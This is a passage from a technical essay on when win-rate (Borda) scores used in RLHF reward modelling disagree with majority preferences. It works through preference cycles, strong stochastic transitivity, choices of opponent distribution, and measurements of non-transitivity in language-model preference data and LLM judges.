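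Xiao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. Most datasets have at most one judge per comparison, so their recorded probabilities are already 0 or 1. But the Condorcet winner in the recorded choices may not be the population's. Suppose a different, randomly drawn judge compares each pair of A, B and C. A wins both of its recorded comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%. With one label per pair, B is therefore more likely than A to be the recorded Condorcet winner. To identify A reliably, a developer would need enough judges on each pair to tell 55% from 50%.

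### A hidden cycle

We can write any preference probability as

P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + (B_μ(y) − B_μ(y')) + c(y, y'),

where c(y, y') is whatever the gap in scores leaves unexplained. For a fixed y, the average of c(y, y') over opponents from μ is zero, because the average of the other terms is already B_μ(y). For A, B and C under a uniform μ, the formula gives the following.

| Contest | Actual probability | 1/2 plus the score gap | Remainder |
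|---|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 0.55 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| **B against C** | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| **C against A** | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.15 |

The remainders form a cycle in which A has an advantage over B, B over C, and C over A, all of the same size. The majority ordering has no cycle because C's advantage over A is smaller than A's lead in score. But A's advantage over B is larger than B's 0.10 lead in score, so A wins that vote. In general, the majority vote and the scores order a pair differently when the remainder favours the lower-scoring response by more than the score gap.

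*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar decomposition to log-odds instead of probabilities. Under a uniform distribution, the log-odds split into a difference in rewards and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every response. The paper's preference model has a separate component for each part, so it can represent cycles that a Bradley–Terry reward cannot.

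### Two peaks on an interval

The same reversal can occur in a continuous space. Let the responses be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let μ be uniform. Suppose that 51% of judges want 0, 49% want 0.5, and every judge prefers the response nearer to the one they want.

Response 0 is the Condorcet winner because the 51% always prefer it. Nearly every opponent gets the other 49% of the votes, so response 0 scores only 0.51. Response 0.5 gets the votes of the 49% against every opponent, and the votes of the 51% when the opponent is above 0.5, which happens half the time. Its score is 0.49 + 0.51/2 = 0.745.

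For the other responses, we average the two groups' percentiles. A response y is at percentile 1 − y for the first group and 1 − 2|y − 0.5| for the second, so

B_μ(y) = 0.51 + 0.47y for y ≤ 0.5, and B_μ(y) = 1.49(1 − y) for y ≥ 0.5.

| Response | Probability that a judge prefers 0 to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| **0.25** | 0.510 | 0.628 |
| **0.5** | 0.510 | 0.745 |
| **0.75** | 0.510 | 0.373 |
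| **1** | 0.755 | 0.000 |

The majority prefers the smaller of any two numbers, but between 0 and 0.5 the score ranks them in the opposite order. Every response between 0 and about 0.66 scores higher than the Condorcet winner. For two responses drawn at random from μ, the score and the majority rank them in opposite orders about 33% of the time.

The majority ordering is also much more sensitive than the scores to the number of judges on each side. If two judges in every hundred switched from wanting 0 to wanting 0.5, the Condorcet winner would change from 0 to 0.5, but no score would change by more than 0.02.

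As with C, the result depends on opponents that few judges want. If μ is continuous, response 0.5 scores higher than response 0 whenever more than about 4% of the opponents are above 0.5. If the opponents are instead distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.5, the scores follow the majority ordering over the whole interval, and response 0 leads response 0.5 by only 0.51 to 0.49.

### Responses on a circle

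When the majority preferences form a cycle, there is no majority ordering to recover, but the score can still produce one. Suppose that each response is an angle, such as the hue of an image's background on a colour wheel, and that

P(θ ≻ φ) = 1/2 + (a/2) sin(θ − φ), where a is between 0 and 1.

A response beats every response less than half a turn behind it and loses to every response less than half a turn ahead. For a = 0.8, three responses spaced 120° apart form a cycle in which each beats the one behind it with probability 0.85. No response is a Condorcet winner, and rotating the circle leaves the preferences unchanged.

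If μ is uniform, the sine averages to zero, so every response scores 1/2. For any other μ, treat each opponent as a point on a circle of radius 1 and average the points. Let R be the distance of this average from the centre and m its direction. Expanding the sine gives

B_μ(θ) = 1/2 + (aR/2) sin(θ − m).

Whenever R is above zero, the response a quarter turn ahead of m has the highest score and the one a quarter turn behind m has the lowest. This ordering comes entirely from μ, since the preferences favour no direction. For example, suppose a = 0.8 and the opponents are uniform between −90° and 90°, so that m = 0° and R is about 0.64. The response at 90° has the highest score, 0.75, and the response at 180° scores 0.50, but the response at 180° beats the one at 90° in a direct vote with probability 0.90.

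A non-uniform μ doesn't always break the tie. If half the opponents are at 0° and half at 180°, then R = 0 and every response again scores 1/2. Huang and colleagues need the same condition for their cyclic component to cancel, namely that the numbers representing the responses in that component average to zero.

If a developer keeps drawing opponents from the latest policy, the ordering can rotate. The best reply to a policy concentrated at 90° is 180°, and once the policy moves there, the best reply is 270°. In a related result, Chen and colleagues prove that with a cycle of three responses, the policy can oscillate indefinitely if each round of training takes some of its opponents from the current policy and the updates are strong enough.

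Angles can also model preferences between texts. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* represents each response by a list of numbers learned from data. In the simplest case, each response has two numbers and all responses lie on a circle, so the log-odds of a preference are the sine of the angle between the two responses. These probabilities don't exactly match the formula above, but a uniform μ still gives every response a score of 1/2 by symmetry.

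*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), a paper on rating players of games, studies a close relative of this example called the disc game and proves that it is either fully transitive or fully cyclic. On the circle, the preferences are transitive if the responses span less than half a turn, because the one furthest ahead then beats all the others. The score can still rank the responses differently. If a = 0.8, the responses run from 0° to 170°, and the opponent is always at 0°, the Condorcet winner at 170° scores 0.57, while the response at 90° scores 0.90.

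### What the score still guarantees

A Condorcet winner scores at least 1/2 under any μ because it has at least an even chance against every opponent. The average score of responses drawn from μ is 1/2, so the Condorcet winner is never below average. If it strictly beats every other response, it can't have the lowest score either. When μ can return another response, the Condorcet winner scores above 1/2, and some other response scores at most 1/2 because the average is 1/2. When μ always returns the Condorcet winner, it scores exactly 1/2 and every other response scores less.

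Similarly, a response that loses to almost every draw from μ (all except a set with probability zero) scores below 1/2. Scores average 1/2 over μ, so some response must score at least 1/2, and the losing response can't have the highest score. In particular, a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other response, never ranks first.

A response can lose to most draws from μ and still score higher than all of them. Suppose a response outside μ loses 49% to 51% against nine-tenths of the draws and beats the rest unanimously, and all the draws tie with one another. The response scores 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 = 0.541, while every draw scores less than 0.51.

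Borda originally argued for his method on the grounds that it avoids electing Condorcet losers. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, retell his example of 21 voters and three candidates. Eight voters rank one candidate first and the other 13 rank it last. That candidate wins under plurality voting because it has the most first places, but it loses both of its head-to-head contests 13 to 8. It gets 16 Borda points, while the others get 28 and 19.

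Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule, meaning a system that awards points for each place in a ranking, that never elects a Condorcet loser. With three candidates, giving second place 0.499 of the points for first place, instead of half, is enough to lose this guarantee. Doi and Nakamura prove that a rule closer to the Borda count does not do better in every election. For any two scoring rules other than the Borda count, there is an election in which the first rule elects a Condorcet loser and the second does not.

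The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* also describes Nanson's method, which uses these guarantees to find the Condorcet winner. It removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats. A Condorcet winner is never below average, so it always survives. For A, B and C, the first round removes C, which scores 0.333. Without C, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.475, so the second round removes B and leaves A.

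### Can a different choice of opponents restore the majority ordering?

Chen and colleagues ask whether some μ makes the score agree with the majority. Their results are about the policy that maximizes the win rate with a KL penalty, but they also apply to the score, because that policy's probabilities rank responses in the same order as the score when the reference policy is uniform.

They first show that no fixed μ with full support (one that can return every response) always gives the Condorcet winner the highest score. Their proof constructs a counterexample for any such μ over three responses. Let μ₃ be the probability that μ returns the third response. The first response beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + μ₃/4, and the second beats the third with probability 1 − μ₃/4. The first response is the Condorcet winner, but the second scores higher by μ₃(1 − μ₃)/4.

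The example with A, B and C has μ₃ = 0.2, and B leads by 0.04. Making the third response rarer changes the counterexample but doesn't eliminate it. With μ₃ = 0.01, the Condorcet winner gets 50.25% of the vote against each rival and still trails by about 0.0025, but this reversal is tiny and the two responses are almost tied.

If we can choose μ after seeing the preferences, we can always find one that puts the Condorcet winner first. Suk and Agarwal's weights make the Condorcet winner the only opponent, which gives it the highest score. Chen and colleagues start with these weights and mix in a small share of uniform draws, so that μ has full support. The Condorcet winner's lead is strict, so it stays first if the uniform share is small enough. For A, B and C, up to a third of the draws can be uniform before C's share of the draws reaches 1/9.

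The same idea works when there is no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group. By the minimax theorem, we can choose opponents from within the Smith set so that each member scores at least 1/2. Every response outside the set loses to all of these opponents, so it scores less than 1/2. Adding a few uniform draws again gives full support and keeps the Smith set ahead. For the cycle of X, Y and Z, equal shares of the three are enough.

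A developer may not know enough about the preferences to choose μ this way. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier comparisons, but leave the method to future work. They also note that the constructions favour responses that people prefer, which a well-trained model should already produce more often than a uniform sampler would.

Other choices of μ can put the Condorcet winner in any position except last. Suppose the first of four responses beats each of the others with probability 0.55, and among the other three, the one earlier in the list wins with probability 0.95. The table gives the scores when the opponent is always the same response.

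| Response | Opponent always second | Opponent always third | Opponent always fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Second** | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Third** | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| **Fourth** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The Condorcet winner has the same score in every column, but it falls from first place to second and then third as the opponent gets weaker. Mixing in a few draws of the other responses doesn't change these positions. Chen and colleagues use the same construction for any set of three or more responses.

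Recovering the whole majority ordering is harder than putting its winner first. Chen and colleagues prove that for some transitive majority preferences, no μ with full support recovers the ordering. The following example with four responses shows why. Each entry is the probability that a judge prefers the row response to the column response.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y₁** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
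| **y₂** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **y₃** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **y₄** | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The majority ordering is y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄. Write s for the combined share of y₁ and y₂ in μ, and t for the combined share of y₃ and y₄. Subtracting the rows gives

B_μ(y₁) − B_μ(y₂) = 0.05s − 0.15t

B_μ(y₃) − B_μ(y₄) = 0.05t − 0.15s.

y₁ scores above y₂ only if s is more than three times t, because y₂ does better than y₁ against the two weaker responses. y₃ scores above y₄ only if t is more than three times s, because y₄ does better than y₃ against the two stronger ones. These conditions can't both hold, so every μ misorders or ties at least one of the two pairs. Strong stochastic transitivity would rule out such conflicts, but these preferences violate it because y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₄ with probability 0.75 each, while y₁ beats y₄ with probability only 0.60.

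## Under what conditions do the score and the majority always agree?

The score and the majority agree for every μ exactly when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that for any three responses, if y is preferred to y' at least half the time, and y' is preferred to y'' at least half the time, then P(y ≻ y'') is at least as large as both P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y''). Preferences that satisfy this condition contain no majority cycles.

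"Agree" means that if y is at least even against y' in a direct vote, y also scores at least as high as y'.

### The proof

The difference between two scores is an average over opponents z drawn from μ:

B_μ(y) − B_μ(y') = E[P(y ≻ z) − P(y' ≻ z)].

If y does at least as well as y' against every possible opponent, this average cannot be negative, whatever μ is. Suppose that strong stochastic transitivity holds and that y is at least even against y'. An opponent z can be above both responses in the majority ordering, between them, or below both.

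If z ranks above both y and y', then z has at least an even chance against y, and y has at least an even chance against y'. The condition then gives P(z ≻ y') ≥ P(z ≻ y), so y loses to z no more often than y' does. If z ranks between them, y has at least an even chance against z, and y' has at most an even chance. If z ranks below both, y has at least an even chance against y', and y' has at least an even chance against z, so the condition gives P(y ≻ z) ≥ P(y' ≻ z). In all three cases, y does at least as well against z as y' does.

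Chen and colleagues prove this direction in one line because they treat the comparison against every opponent as part of the definition of strong transitivity. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) define the condition the same way in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*.

For the converse, suppose the condition fails. Then there are three responses y, y' and y'' such that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y'') are both at least 1/2, but P(y ≻ y'') is smaller than one of them.

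Suppose y is at least even against y', and y' is at least even against y''. If P(y ≻ y'') is smaller than P(y' ≻ y''), let μ always return y''. Then y' scores higher than y. If P(y ≻ y'') is smaller than P(y ≻ y'), let μ always return y. Then y'' scores higher than y'. In both cases, the score disagrees with the majority. Requiring μ to have full support would not prevent this, because the two scores keep the same order if μ returns other responses with small enough probability.

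Such a disagreement can arise in real choices. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reports data on female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The most popular of three males won 63% of trials against the runner-up and 69% against the third male, but the runner-up won 84% against the third. The most popular male has the highest score if all three are equally common as opponents, but the runner-up overtakes him once the third male makes up more than about 46% of opponents. Strong stochastic transitivity is therefore necessary for agreement under every μ, but not for agreement under a particular μ.

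### Ties and strict orderings

If two responses tie in a direct vote, strong stochastic transitivity applies in both directions, so each does at least as well as the other against every opponent. Their win rates against each opponent are therefore equal, and they have the same score for every μ.

Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, gives an example where this fails. One option beats a second with probability 0.75 and a third with probability 0.67, and the second and third tie. The third loses to the first less often than the second does, so it scores higher whenever μ gives the first positive probability. The score never reverses a majority here, but it separates two tied options. Under the definitions used by Chen and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, we can break the tie in favour of the third option, so the example satisfies their versions of the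 condition.

If a majority of 1/2 + m prefers y to y', strong stochastic transitivity gives

B_μ(y) − B_μ(y') ≥ m(μ(y) + μ(y')).

The right side is what the direct contest adds to the lead, and no other opponent can reduce that lead. The majority's choice therefore scores strictly higher if μ can return either response, which full support guarantees. Without full support, the two scores may be equal. Suppose K beats L, L beats M and K beats M, each with probability 0.6. If the opponent is always M, K and L both score 0.6, although 60% of judges prefer K to L.

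In a continuous space, μ may give both y and y' probability zero. The score of y is still strictly higher if preference probabilities vary continuously with the opponent and μ gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of y. Since y does better than y' when the opponent is y itself, it then also does better against opponents close to y.

### A single scale of value

Psychologists arrived at almost the same condition by asking when a single scale of value can explain people's choices between two options. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved that several conditions for this are equivalent. Ryan restates their theorem and proves it again.

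The first is simple scalability, which means that every option has a value u(y) and that

P(y ≻ y') = F(u(y), u(y')),

where F strictly increases with the first value and strictly decreases with the second. A link function is a special case in which only the difference between the values matters.

Simple scalability is equivalent to substitutability, which means that, for every opponent z, y beats y' at least half the time exactly when y does at least as well as y' against z. Ranking by win rate against any single opponent therefore gives the majority ordering, including its ties. Simple scalability is also equivalent to independence, which means that if y does at least as well as y' against one opponent, it does so against all of them. The order of the scores therefore cannot depend on μ.

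Tversky and Russo's theorem also includes a stricter form of strong stochastic transitivity. In this form, if the first two majorities are both strict, P(y ≻ y'') must be strictly larger than both other probabilities. The score and the majority then agree for every μ, even one without full support, with no exceptions for ties. The 0.6 example satisfies the ordinary form but not the stricter one, because K and L do equally well against M.

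Ryan's proof fixes one option and defines the value of every other option as the probability of beating it. This win rate is the generalized Borda score with a single opponent. Gérard Debreu had used essentially the same construction in 1958.

Tversky and Russo used the name "strong stochastic transitivity" for the stricter form, which can cause confusion. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, credit them with showing that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to independence, which is true only of the stricter form. Ryan credits Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak with the result for the ordinary form. They proved in 1959 that it holds exactly when any option that is at least even against y' also does at least as well as y' against every opponent. Most of the theorem about scores is therefore more than sixty years old, and the remaining step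 is to average over μ.

### From Bradley–Terry to any majority ordering

The four conditions, from strongest to weakest, are the Bradley–Terry model, a model with any strictly increasing link, strong stochastic transitivity, and a majority ordering without cycles. For three responses, three probabilities determine the whole matrix, so a short table is enough to distinguish the conditions.

| Responses | First beats second | Second beats third | First beats third | Strongest condition met |
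|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G, H, J** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Strictly increasing link |
| **K, L, M** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| **A, B, C** | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Majority ordering without cycles |

G beats H with odds of 3 to 1, and H beats J with the same odds. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies these odds, so G would have to beat J with odds of 9 to 1, or probability 0.90. But rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for G, H and J produce the table's values under any strictly increasing link F with F(1) = 0.75 and F(2) = 0.80.

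He and Natenzon describe another test, which Duncan Luce published in 1959. If we compare each pair among three responses once, independently, the results can form a cycle in either direction. If no win probability is zero, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when the two directions are equally likely for every three responses. For G, H and J, the probabilities of the two cycles are 0.1125 and 0.05, so the model does not hold.

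No strictly increasing link F can produce the preferences for K, L and M. K's reward would have to exceed L's by some d > 0 with F(d) = 0.6, and L's reward would have to exceed M's by the same amount. K's reward would then exceed M's by 2d, so K would beat M with probability above 0.6, but the actual probability is 0.6. Strong stochastic transitivity allows all three probabilities to be equal, and K, L and M keep their order under every μ, with some ties. Ryan uses a similar matrix, adapted from a 1965 example by Luce and Patrick Suppes, in which all three probabilities are 2/3.

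This example depends on equal probabilities, and a link with a flat stretch could reproduce it. Shah and colleagues give an example that no link can reproduce. Four cars have fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and the more economical cars are also more comfortable. A buyer always chooses a car that is more economical by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise compares comfort. The first car beats the second with probability 6/8 and the third with probability 7/8. The third beats the fourth with probability 5/8, and the second always beats the fourth.

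No link can produce these choices. If one could, the first car's lead over the second would be larger than the third's lead over the fourth, because 6/8 is larger than 5/8. Adding the gap between the second and third cars to both leads shows that the first car's lead over the third would be larger than the second's lead over the fourth. The first car would then beat the third at least as often as the second beats the fourth, but the first beats the third only 7/8 of the time, while the second always beats the fourth. The majority and the score still agree for every μ, because each car does at least as well as the next against every opponent.

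Shah and colleagues also show that replacing the Bradley–Terry model with strong stochastic transitivity need not make the probabilities much harder to estimate. With one comparison for every pair of n items, the average squared error can fall almost as fast as 1/n, which is about the rate for a model with a known link. But the method that achieves this has to search all orderings of the items, which is impractical when n is large. If we assume only that the majority preferences have no cycles, no method can do much better in the worst case than it could with no assumption at all.

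A, B and C satisfy one of the last two conditions but not the other. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C with probability at least 0.95. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) divides preferences into four classes, one of which contains preferences that a reward can represent but a Bradley–Terry reward cannot. A reward in this sense only has to reproduce the majority ordering, so A, B, C and K, L, M both belong to this class. Even when a reward can represent the majority ordering, then, the score may not follow it.

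Strong stochastic transitivity is much more restrictive than the absence of cycles. He and Natenzon measure how restrictive a condition is by counting the orders of the preference probabilities it allows, assuming no two are equal. Given a majority ordering of three responses, the probabilities can be ordered in six ways, and strong stochastic transitivity allows only the two in which the first response's lead over the third is the largest. It allows 16 of 720 orders for four responses and one in 4,725 for five. Real preferences are not spread evenly over these orders, so the counts are weak evidence of how often the condition holds.

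### Similar options are easier to compare

An example by the statistician Leonard Savage, which He and Natenzon retell, shows why strong stochastic transitivity can fail. A child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper then brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't choose between it and the pony. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to choose the second bicycle over the pony at least as often as over the first bicycle.

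The same can happen with responses to a prompt. Suppose that judges split evenly between a poem and an essay, and also between the poem and a copy of the essay with one typo corrected, but always prefer the corrected essay to the original. Against the corrected essay, the original scores 0 and the poem scores 0.5. If μ often returns the corrected essay, the original ranks well below the poem, even though judges split evenly between the two.

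Tversky and Russo (1969) found evidence of this effect. They showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which was larger. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each one half the time when comparing them. The inmates correctly chose a slightly larger third rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 85% in both cases.

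He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this effect:

P(y ≻ y') = F((u(y) − u(y')) / d(y, y')),

where F is a strictly increasing link and d(y, y') is a distance that measures how different the two options are. A given difference in value produces a larger majority when the options are similar. They prove that on a finite set this model is equivalent to moderate transitivity. If y beats y' and y' beats y'', this condition requires P(y ≻ y'') to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. The frogs' choices satisfy moderate transitivity, so it isn't enough to make the score and the majority agree.

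The evidence on strong stochastic transitivity is mixed. He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which concluded that people frequently violate it but often satisfy the weaker versions. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study that rejected every link it tested but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held. The choice of options may explain some of the difference, because violations are most likely when some pairs are much more alike than others.

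### Two groups with different rewards

Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail when every judge follows a Bradley–Terry model, if different judges have different rewards. In the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them rewards of 3, 9 and 4. Averaging the two types' preference probabilities gives the following.

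| Contest | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second beats first** | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.502 |
| **First beats third** | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 |
| **Second beats third** | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.520 |

A majority prefers the second response to the first, and the first to the third. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the second response to beat the third with probability at least 0.575, but it does so with probability only 0.520. Because of this violation, the first two responses swapped order when the third became more common in the data.

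With two equally large groups, the majority always prefers whichever of y and y' has the higher average reward. If d₁ and d₂ are the leads of y over y' in the two groups' rewards, a majority prefers y when σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1. Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this is the same as d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0. The average rewards in the example are 4.5, 5 and 4, which give the majority ordering above. Majority cycles are therefore impossible with two equal groups, but the score can still disagree with the majority.

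If the groups differ in size, majority preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose 60% of judges give three responses rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the other 40% give them 5, 2.5 and 0. The first response then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability about 0.53. So the combined preferences may have no majority ordering even if a Bradley–Terry model fits every judge.

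### When only the top place matters

A weaker condition is enough for a developer who wants only the best response. Suk and Agarwal's general identifiability condition requires one response to do at least as well as every other response against each possible opponent. That response then has the highest score for every μ, possibly tied with others. The converse also holds. If a response has the highest score for every μ, it has the highest score when μ always returns the same opponent. Since this is true for every choice of opponent, the response meets the condition.

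The top response must be a weak Condorcet winner, meaning that it has at least an even chance against every other response. Any other response has an even chance against itself, and the top response must do at least as well against it. The condition doesn't restrict how the remaining responses compare with each other, so they can even form a cycle.

| | T | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
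| **U** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **V** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **W** | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

T has the largest entry in every column, so it ranks first for every μ. The order of U, V and W depends on μ. If the opponent is always V, for example, U ranks second and W last, but if the opponent is always U, W ranks second and V last.

On a finite set, strong stochastic transitivity implies this condition, but the existence of a Condorcet winner does not. Suppose A beats both B and C, but B does better than A against C. Then A is a Condorcet winner among the three but doesn't meet the condition.

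### Averaging majority verdicts instead

Another way to make the two orderings agree is to average majority verdicts instead of probabilities, which gives the Copeland score when μ is uniform. If the majority ordering has no cycles, including cycles that involve ties, the verdicts satisfy strong stochastic transitivity even when the original probabilities do not. The average verdict therefore agrees with the majority for every μ. In an ordering without ties, the lead of y over a lower response y' is

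(μ(y) + μ(y'))/2 + the probability that μ returns a response between them.

A Condorcet winner that strictly beats every other response has the highest average verdict, even if the others form a cycle, because no response can do better than win every contest. If the sampling distribution has full support, no other response has as high an average.

Xiao and colleagues fit a reward to majority labels, a method they call Copeland RLHF. When the data cover every pair, the rewards follow the Copeland score, so they reproduce the majority ordering whenever one exists.

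When the majority ordering has no ties or cycles, the result doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as every pair appears. Spacing the rewards far apart in the majority order makes every label almost certain under the Bradley–Terry model, so the loss approaches zero. Any other order contradicts at least one label, which keeps the loss above a positive minimum. Uneven sampling therefore can't reverse the order of rewards fitted to majority labels, though it can when they are fitted to individual votes, as it did for D, E and F.

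An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, try to get a similar result from individual votes with a loss that levels off once one reward is clearly ahead of the other and includes a penalty on large gaps. They prove that for a single pair, the best reward gap favours the majority's choice. But when one reward function has to fit many pairs, each pair still counts in proportion to its margin, so a 95% majority has nine times the weight of a 55% one. If the penalty is strong enough to keep all the gaps small, the loss is nearly quadratic. Its best fit then follows the ordinary Borda score when all pairs are equally common, which would again put B first among A, B and C.

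Majority labels discard the size of each majority, and the fitted rewards can't recover it. A strict Condorcet winner never loses a label, so its reward has no finite best value. A developer who optimizes the reward with a KL penalty could therefore end up with a policy that almost always returns the winner, whether its majorities were 51% or 99%. Limiting the size of the rewards would prevent this, but the gaps between rewards would then depend on the limit and the pattern of wins, not on the size of the majorities.

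The verdicts are also hard to estimate when a vote is close. A pair that splits 55 to 45 needs about 270 judges for the recorded majority to be right 95% of the time, and a pair that splits 51 to 49 needs about 6,800.

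## How often do the orderings differ in language-model data?

Hosseini and colleagues made the most direct measurement, using samples of 64 responses to the same prompt. The highest-scoring response was also a Condorcet winner in 73.8% of the samples. Most other studies measure majority cycles or failures of strong stochastic transitivity. Such failures allow the score and the majority to disagree, but measuring them doesn't show how often this happens.

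### Choosing the best of 64 responses

The responses came from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and a learned preference model estimated the preference probability for every pair. In 26.2% of samples, the response with the highest Borda score was not the Condorcet winner, either because a different response was or because there was none. Samples without a Condorcet winner have no majority favourite. Hosseini and colleagues report only the total for the two cases, so the share of samples in which the highest-scoring response differed from the majority favourite could be anywhere from zero to 26.2%.

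Small errors in the preference model could also change this figure a lot. A Condorcet winner among 64 responses has to win all 63 of its contests. Suppose the highest-scoring response really would win them all, but the preference model gets each contest wrong with probability 0.5%, independently. The response would then appear to win all 63 only 73% of the time, so errors this small could account for the whole 26.2%. Errors could also hide real disagreements.

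The 73.8% figure covers only the top place, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the ordering. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if judges' rankings are random, the probability of a majority cycle among some of the responses approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A cycle among poor responses doesn't prevent another response from being the Condorcet winner, so the 73.8% figure could hold even if nearly every sample contained a cycle.

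### Does the choice of method change the win rate?

Hosseini and colleagues also compared choosing the highest-scoring response with playing the equilibrium of the pairwise game, a mixture of responses that no response in the sample beats more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always returns it. The table gives win rates against reference answers on TLDR (summarization), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (instruction following).

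| | Single random response | Highest score | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TLDR** | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| **HelpSteer2** | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| **UltraFeedback** | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The equilibrium did slightly better on all three datasets, but each had only 100 test prompts, so a gap of one percentage point equals one prompt changing from a loss to a win. If the two methods chose different responses on about 26 prompts, the standard error of the gap would be roughly 3 points, about as large as the biggest gap in the table.

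Even a precise estimate of the gap would not isolate the effect of following the majority. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is a random mixture rather than the top of an ordering. The test also used a different judge, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared each chosen response with a reference answer, while the score averages over draws from the Llama model.

A separate HelpSteer2 experiment compared a fitted Bradley–Terry reward with a pairwise preference model, both started from the same language model and trained on the same pairs. With 128 candidates per prompt, the response with the highest fitted reward won 64.0% of the time, the equilibrium under the pairwise model won 68.0%, and a random candidate won 47.0%. This comparison changes both the preference model and the selection rule, so either could explain the gap between the first two. Choosing the response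 with the highest Borda score under the same pairwise model would separate the two effects. The fitted reward also may not rank responses by Borda score, because its training pairs were not independent draws from the policy that produced the candidates.

### Preferences built from human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in ratings to get a preference probability.

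| Preferences among the four responses | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly transitive** | 4,924 | 65.7% |
| **Majority cycle** | 118 | 1.6% |
| **Neither** | 2,455 | 32.7% |

The score and the majority agree for every μ in the first row. In the other two rows, they disagree for at least one μ. In one of the cyclic examples, they disagree under a uniform μ. The first response beats the second with probability 0.73, but the second has the highest score of the four, 0.60, while the first scores 0.50. The second response gains most of its lead by beating the fourth with probability 0.88, whereas the first only ties with the fourth.

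The violations of strong transitivity come from switching attributes between pairs. If every pair had used the same attribute, the Bradley–Terry model would have held exactly and all 7,497 sets would have been strongly transitive. Real judges may switch much less, or more regularly, so these shares don't measure how often human votes would form cycles.

Chen and colleagues then simulated 3,000 rounds of training on these sets. The oscillation they had proved for a cycle of three responses was also common on the cyclic sets, and it grew with stronger updates or more opponents from the latest policy. On the strongly transitive sets, the same changes generally made the policies concentrate on fewer responses.

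### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than a person. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often such judges produce cycles. They took three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and had the judge compare every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of instructions on which the averaged verdicts were not transitive.

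| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **All far apart** | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| **Best far ahead, other two close** | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| **Best two close, third far behind** | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| **All close** | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than chance.

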